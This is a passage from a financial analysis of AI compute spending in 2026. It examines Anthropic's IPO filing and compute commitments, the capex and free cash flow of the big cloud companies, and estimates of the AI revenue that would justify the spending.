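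In February, Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year. A developer with $10 billion of revenue that finances one gigawatt this way is betting that its revenue will roughly double. With twenty gigawatts, it needs at least $200 billion of revenue a year, and every supplier is relying on the same forecast.

This is a sensible distinction, but it leaves out what happens to the supplier's money when the forecast fails. Anthropic's own deals show the problem. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, describes an agreement under which Google, which sells Anthropic compute and owns shares in it, bought about $10 billion of new shares and offered up to $20 billion more. Google can defer money tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Amazon offered up to $15 billion, in steps that depend on compute milestones. So some of Google's money may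 be missing in exactly the case where Anthropic needs it, a year in which revenue is late. (Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets.)

Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and also lends it money for the rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash. At 9% a year, a debt grows by 54% in five years. Deferring the interest helps a company if its revenue arrives a year late, but leaves it with a larger debt if the revenue never arrives.

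### How much has Anthropic promised to pay?

Companies that want to list shares in the United States must publish a prospectus, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October. It left the total for compute commitments blank, so readers added up the parts and got different totals. Fortune published three on the first day, two from Kahn and one from Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Mowshowitz (2026) gave another in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic filled in the total on 2 November and raised it on 10 November, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports.

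| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| at least $475 billion | Kahn | cloud compute only |
| up to $567 billion | Forlini | planned spending on compute |
| up to $750 billion | Kahn | cloud compute and chip leases |
| roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz | compute commitments |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | all purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | the same, updated |

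The gap between $475 billion and $895 billion is mostly leases and commitments added after June. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) lists $265.6 billion of purchase commitments at the end of June, $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and about $245 billion added since. These come to about $832 billion, but the categories overlap, so the sum is inexact. The $895 billion total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed price, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

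At least $276.2 billion of this can't be cancelled. That is the sum of Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft in Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the machines, although it pays only as the suppliers deliver them. Zinner reports that Anthropic can leave these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the problem.

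Anthropic is firmly committed to at most about $682 billion of the $895.4 billion total. Radar Digital reports that the other $213.8 billion belongs to agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build. But the $682 billion may include Anthropic's deal to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Either side can end that deal on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The deal costs about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, while only $4.3 billion of the conditional $213.8 billion falls due within a year, so Anthropic must be counting most of the deal outside the conditional amount. Without the deal, Anthropic's firm commitments would be closer to $561 billion.

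### Results up to the third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's results look catastrophic or healthy depending on the line. The first-quarter figures below are the first-half totals minus the second quarter.

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | loss of $1.7 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | profit of $974 million | $66.3 billion |
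| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | loss of $567 million | $23.3 billion |

The enormous net losses are mostly an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares. When the shares rose in value, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss although it paid out no money. Mowshowitz dismisses the charge and calls Anthropic profitable, citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, also explains the charge but says that the company is "losing money nonetheless". Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half, which supports Garfinkle, but it made an operating profit in the second quarter, which supports Mowshowitz.

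Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than its long-term contracts, and on a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made about $1.4 billion. The loss doesn't fit Amodei's claim to Patel that a developer makes a loss when it overestimates demand and a profit when it underestimates it, because Anthropic had ordered too little compute in advance and then paid extra to catch up. Ordering too little can therefore lose a developer money as well as customers, which gives Anthropic a decent reason to sign more long contracts.

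Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the same quarter. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices and discounts cut revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Lower prices shrink the margin that Amodei relies on.

His DealBook forecast of $20 billion or $50 billion was too low. He was almost certainly talking about run rates, since Anthropic booked only about $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and can't have booked $8 billion by the end of the year. The run rate was $14 billion in early 2026, according to The Decoder, and $47 billion in May, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and will pass $50 billion for the year if the fourth quarter matches the third. Another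 quarter of 47% growth would take annualized revenue to almost $100 billion. Amodei had told Patel that Anthropic's orders wouldn't fully cover that tenfold growth.

### Did Anthropic abandon its caution?

Ma (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* that Anthropic announced a plan in November 2025 to spend $50 billion on American data centres. A year later it had promised $900.9 billion, which might suggest that Amodei had started doing what he accused others of.

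Anthropic's commitments may instead have followed its revenue, and the figures mostly support this. At the end of 2025 it had about $105 billion of purchase commitments and unstarted leases, between ten and eleven times its revenue run rate. By November 2026 the total was about thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so commitments had grown faster than sales, but not by much. The payments also run to 2045, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. OpenAI has less revenue and plans to spend $171 billion a year on compute and infrastructure over a similar period, though Anthropic's figure is mostly signed contracts rather than planned spending.

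But past revenue doesn't guarantee the future revenue needed to pay these bills, as Amodei himself pointed out. A rough version of his 10th-percentile test supposes that Anthropic's revenue stops growing, as OpenAI's run rate did in October and November. Anthropic would then take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Together these come to about $435 billion, less than the $451.6 billion it owes even before it pays any staff. It would have to cancel what it could, or raise more money from investors after its growth had stopped.

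If revenue instead grew by half once more and then stopped, Anthropic would have about $30 billion a year left after paying for compute. Its other costs ran at about $16 billion a year in the first half of 2026, so it would probably survive. The difference between the two cases is roughly one more quarter of growth like the last one. A 10th-percentile scenario for a company growing this fast may well include that quarter, so Amodei can reasonably say he has kept to his rule. But the margin for error is small, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need still more compute.

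Investors were willing to take the risk when Anthropic went public. The company sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) called the sale the biggest public stock offering ever. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, a price that makes sense only if revenue keeps growing for years.

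That morning Amodei told CNBC that it was difficult to predict how much compute Anthropic would need, according to a post on X relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. treated this as a worrying admission for anyone who owns shares in chipmakers or data centres. Amodei had already called it a "hellish demand prediction problem" in February, when he was explaining why Anthropic had held back on compute. By November, however, the company had signed for about $900 billion.

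## How do the leaders of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI justify their spending?

The big technology companies also have to order machines before they know how much demand there will be, but most of their leaders worry more about ordering too few. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), held that July, an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, whether the industry might have built too much by 2025. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He said that even if Google overinvested, the infrastructure was "widely useful", had "long useful lives" and could be used for other work.

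Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made much the same argument on a podcast in September 2025. He said it would be "very unfortunate" if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he thought it would be worse to build on the assumption that superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans) was five years away and find it was possible in three (Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*).

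The argument weighs the risk of building too early against the risk of building too late. Suppose building too early would lose Meta $200 billion, and building too late would lose it $1 trillion in business. Building early is the better bet if the chance that AI arrives early is above about 17%. But Meta has promised to spend at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. If it stood to lose all of that, the chance would have to be above 37.5%.

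So the argument gets weaker as the spending grows. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft's combined capital expenditure (capex), which covers long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, was about $250 billion in 2024, and they plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

The loss from being late is harder to estimate, and it may be smaller than Pichai and Zuckerberg think. Anthropic held back on compute, and the resulting shortage cost it money, but it still overtook OpenAI in revenue. Google has more reason to worry because AI threatens its existing business. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, and that investors feared AI was "cannibalizing the franchise".

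Pichai could also be right about Google even if the industry as a whole overbuilds, because each company builds partly in response to its rivals and they can't all win the same customers. Research Affiliates' *Moat or Mirage* accepts that underinvesting may cost a company more than overinvesting, and concludes that the spending may be "entirely rational even if it is unprofitable".

### Railways last longer than chips

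Zuckerberg thought AI might follow the pattern of railways and of the fibre-optic cables laid during the dot-com boom. Kiplinger quotes him as saying that in both cases people were chasing something that turned out to be very valuable. But the builders borrowed too much, and many went out of business when the economy faltered or demand arrived a couple of years late. He thought AI might escape this if models kept improving and demand kept growing.

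AI spending is similar in scale to the railway and telecoms booms. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) puts it at an average of 1.9% of American GDP from 2022 to 2029, based partly on forecasts, compared with 2.3% for railways between 1865 and 1890 and 1.1% for telecoms and fibre around 2000.

The assets are very different, though. A bankrupt railway left behind track that its next owner could use for decades. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet put about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years, so a two-year delay uses up a third of their life. The other 35% went into data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years.

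Suppose a company pays $100 for a server that lasts five years, and its investors want a return of 10% a year. The server has to earn about $26 a year after running costs. If customers arrive two years late, the server has only three years left and must earn about $49 a year. It would probably struggle to earn even $26 by then, because it would be competing with newer, more efficient chips.

Pichai's phrase "long useful lives" therefore fits the buildings better than most of what Google is buying. Alphabet itself estimates that its servers and networking equipment will be useful for six years. If it divides its 2026 capex as it did in the third quarter, about $130 billion would go to this equipment. That works out to about $22 billion a year over six years, but $43 billion a year if the equipment is worth running for only three. Research Affiliates argues that spending like this is closer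 to a running expense than to a lasting addition to a company's assets.

### Who would rent the spare machines?

Pichai's claim that spare capacity can go to other work has held up so far. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). In the third quarter, cloud revenue grew 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which develops its own models, has even leased capacity to its competitor Anthropic.

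But this evidence comes from a time of shortage, and in a glut Google would need to find other uses for its machines. If Google has too many because demand for AI disappointed, Amazon and Microsoft probably will too. Google could use some of its spare machines for search and YouTube. Meta has fewer options, because it earns money from AI mainly by improving its advertising and doesn't have a large cloud business.

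The cloud companies also depend on the same few customers, and own shares in some of them. Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, two economists who argue that AI is a bubble, write in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (2026) that if cheap open models take business from OpenAI or Anthropic, the cloud companies lose demand for their compute and money on their shares at the same time.

Musk thinks the neoclouds will fail first. He had already predicted "stranded compute" in half-finished data centres, and on 25 October 2026 he posted that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'* that Musk predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" for more than 200 neoclouds.

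Musk exempted SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent, from his prediction because it had just borrowed $40 billion for chips, had an investment-grade credit rating, and earned money from rocket launches and its Starlink satellite internet service (Wheatley, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts neocloud shakeout as credit for AI infrastructure dries up*). SpaceXAI competes with the neoclouds by renting out compute, so Musk gains if lenders avoid them.

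The accounts of CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, give Musk some support. It had $35.6 billion of debt and $5.5 billion of cash at the end of June, and in October the price of insuring its debt implied a default risk of more than 60% over five years. Such prices tend to overstate the risk, because sellers want to be paid for taking it. CoreWeave replied that lenders distinguish between speculative capacity and companies with contracted revenue. It had a $104 billion contract backlog and had borrowed another $4.2 billion in September, so Musk was probably exaggerating, at least about the larger firms.

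His case for exempting SpaceX is weaker than he made it sound, because Anthropic can end its rental at short notice from early 2027. If it did, SpaceX would be in the same position as a neocloud that had lost its tenant, except that Starlink's income could help pay the interest.

### Nadella's test and Jassy's denial

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in January 2026 that for AI not to be a bubble, its benefits must be "much more evenly spread". He said a telltale sign of a bubble would be "if all we're talking about are the tech firms". His example of a benefit outside the tech industry was a successful drug that AI had helped speed through clinical trials.

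This is a reasonable test of demand, because customers outside the industry must eventually pay for the data centres, but it doesn't test whether investors have overpaid. Railways benefited people far outside the railway business and still ruined many of their investors. Nadella also has an interest in spreading the benefits, since Microsoft sells AI to the companies that would receive them.

Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* finds that AI has so far brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Apollo, an investment firm, reportedly led SpaceX's $40 billion financing, so it has money at stake in AI's success. AI could still be useful to companies outside tech, which may be passing savings on to customers or still learning to use it. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, note that electricity supplied 5%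 of mechanical power in 1900 and took another 30 years to reach 80%. AI adoption that slow would outlast the servers Microsoft buys in 2026.

In April 2026 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that, "at least for Amazon", AI was not over-hyped, was not a bubble and would bring appealing returns. Five months earlier Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chairman, had called AI "a kind of industrial bubble", comparing it to a 1990s biotech boom that lost investors money but produced some life-saving drugs.

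In October Amazon said its cloud business, AWS, could reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue in five to ten years. AWS took in $46 billion in the third quarter, so it would have to grow about 40% a year to get there in five years, or 18% to get there in ten. AWS is currently growing 39%, so reaching $1 trillion in ten years looks quite achievable. It also made an operating profit of $17.8 billion that quarter.

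But AWS's capital spending was $51.1 billion, more than its revenue. Accountants spread the cost of a machine over the years it is in use, so most of this spending will reduce profits in later years, and Jassy's "yes" on returns is still a forecast.

### How much of the cushion is left?

These companies can afford a mistake more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic because they have profits from other businesses. Zuckerberg said that Meta's survival didn't depend on AI, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep raising money, which depended partly on economic conditions outside their control. Bernstein and Cummings agree that Google can largely pay for its AI from advertising, a "lifeline" the two labs don't have.

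Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of contractual commitments, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), compared with Anthropic's $900.9 billion. But Alphabet's commitments equal about two years of its revenue at its third-quarter rate, while Anthropic's equal about thirteen years of its own.

The companies' free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for capex, is shrinking quickly, though. Each company measures it slightly differently.

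| | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Capex planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion over the twelve months to September, down 70% from $209 billion a year earlier. Microsoft's figure looks better partly because suppliers delivered some capacity late. 王 reports that the rating agency S&P expects these four, Oracle and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and not to recover until 2029.

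Alphabet's free cash flow for the quarter would have been negative even without a $5.2 billion European fine. The quarter also included the cost of building up an inventory of chips to sell. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet's capex was 121% of its operating cash flow and that it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. In June it had announced an equity raise of $84.8 billion. The shares fell more than 12% the day after the results, their worst day ever. Gerut quotes the analyst Luke Lango calling this "a ‘how do we pay for it’ problem not a ‘nobody wants it’ problem."

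Lango is probably right, but the railway builders Zuckerberg mentioned got into trouble because they had to find outside money for a valuable technology. The four companies are much stronger than those builders. Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the quarter, and in a bad year it could cut its plans and survive. Losing Zuckerberg's "couple hundred billion dollars" would still be serious for Meta, because that is more than two years of its operating profit at the third-quarter rate, even after excluding a $9.9 billion legal charge from its costs.

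All of this assumes the other businesses stay healthy and the new ones grow. Amazon and Alphabet have both said they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' spending could reach $1 trillion. Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* says lenders are counting on the largest cloud companies to triple their operating cash flow, from $600 billion to $2 trillion.

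### How much revenue would justify the spending?

Bernstein and Cummings do the server calculation for six companies: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. They take each year's AI capex as given and work out how much revenue would pay it back, discounting later revenue. In their low case, the companies only cover their cost of capital. In their high case, the companies earn as much on AI as on their existing businesses. Bernstein and Cummings note that companies expect chips to bring in revenue for five to six years.

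They estimate that the six have spent $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion from it. The six are forecast to spend $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030, which would require $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion of AI revenue over ten years. The lower figure is about as much as the six earned from all their businesses in the past ten years.

A journalist at the Economist collected estimates from several other analysts. Bernstein and Cummings report that these all fall between $2.4 trillion and $3.0 trillion a year in added AI revenue by 2030, five to six times the present level. Bloomberg's *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says* (2025) includes an earlier estimate from the consulting firm Bain.

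In *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist*, Pringle (2026) reports two estimates from November. Robert Bittencourt of Apollo estimates that running a gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $7 billion a year, and that customers would have to pay about $20 billion for the cloud company, the model developer and the app maker each to earn a margin. Apollo expects roughly 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, estimates what AI must earn to cover its costs and satisfy investors.

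| Estimate | AI revenue needed per year | By | Will AI earn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, September 2025 | $2 trillion | 2030 | likely $800 billion short |
| Range in Bernstein and Cummings | $2.4–3.0 trillion, added | 2030 | eventually, but too late |
| Bittencourt, November 2026 | $1.5–2 trillion | end of 2028 | "achievable" |
| Zandi, November 2026 | $780 billion | 2030 | $120 billion short |

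The agreement between the estimates in the Economist's collection is weaker evidence than it looks. They probably use similar forecasts of capex and similar chip lives, so they could all be wrong together. They also treat the spending as settled, when companies whose revenue disappoints can build less and will then need less. (Alphabet's $1.08 trillion of commitments limits how far it can do this.)

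The "five to six times" figure also depends on what counts as AI revenue. It implies current AI revenue of about $500 billion a year. Bernstein and Cummings's own September figures imply that the six companies earned less than $200 billion from AI in the past year, so that revenue would have to grow about thirteenfold or more to reach the same total.

Forecasts of revenue vary even more than estimates of how much revenue the companies need. Zandi's estimate of the revenue they need is far lower than the others, but he still finds a shortfall because he expects only $660 billion in 2030. That would give investors a return of about 4%, roughly what they could get from government bonds. The bank UBS expects more than $3.1 trillion that year.

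The best argument for the higher forecasts is how fast revenue has grown. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It would pass $2.4 trillion in 2029 if it tripled every year from August 2026, or reach about $2.1 trillion by the end of 2030 if it doubled every year.

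You and Bye think the jump in 2026 may be a one-off caused by better coding agents, much as OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after ChatGPT launched and then slowed to tripling. They think each improvement in the models may instead open up a new market, and they don't predict which will happen. The cloud companies' revenue is also separate from the labs' revenue, since a lab can pay its cloud bill with investors' money. Bernstein and Cummings say the required revenue is even higher if they leave out what cloud companies earn from labs those companies partly own.

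Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue growth has diverged since August. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, which would more than quadruple it if that rate lasted a year, while OpenAI's run rate was flat in October and November. Cummings and Pichai disagree mostly about when AI will pay off, since Cummings expects it to produce "trillions of dollars of profits" eventually. By Alphabet's estimate, the servers it bought in 2026 have until about 2032 to earn back their cost.
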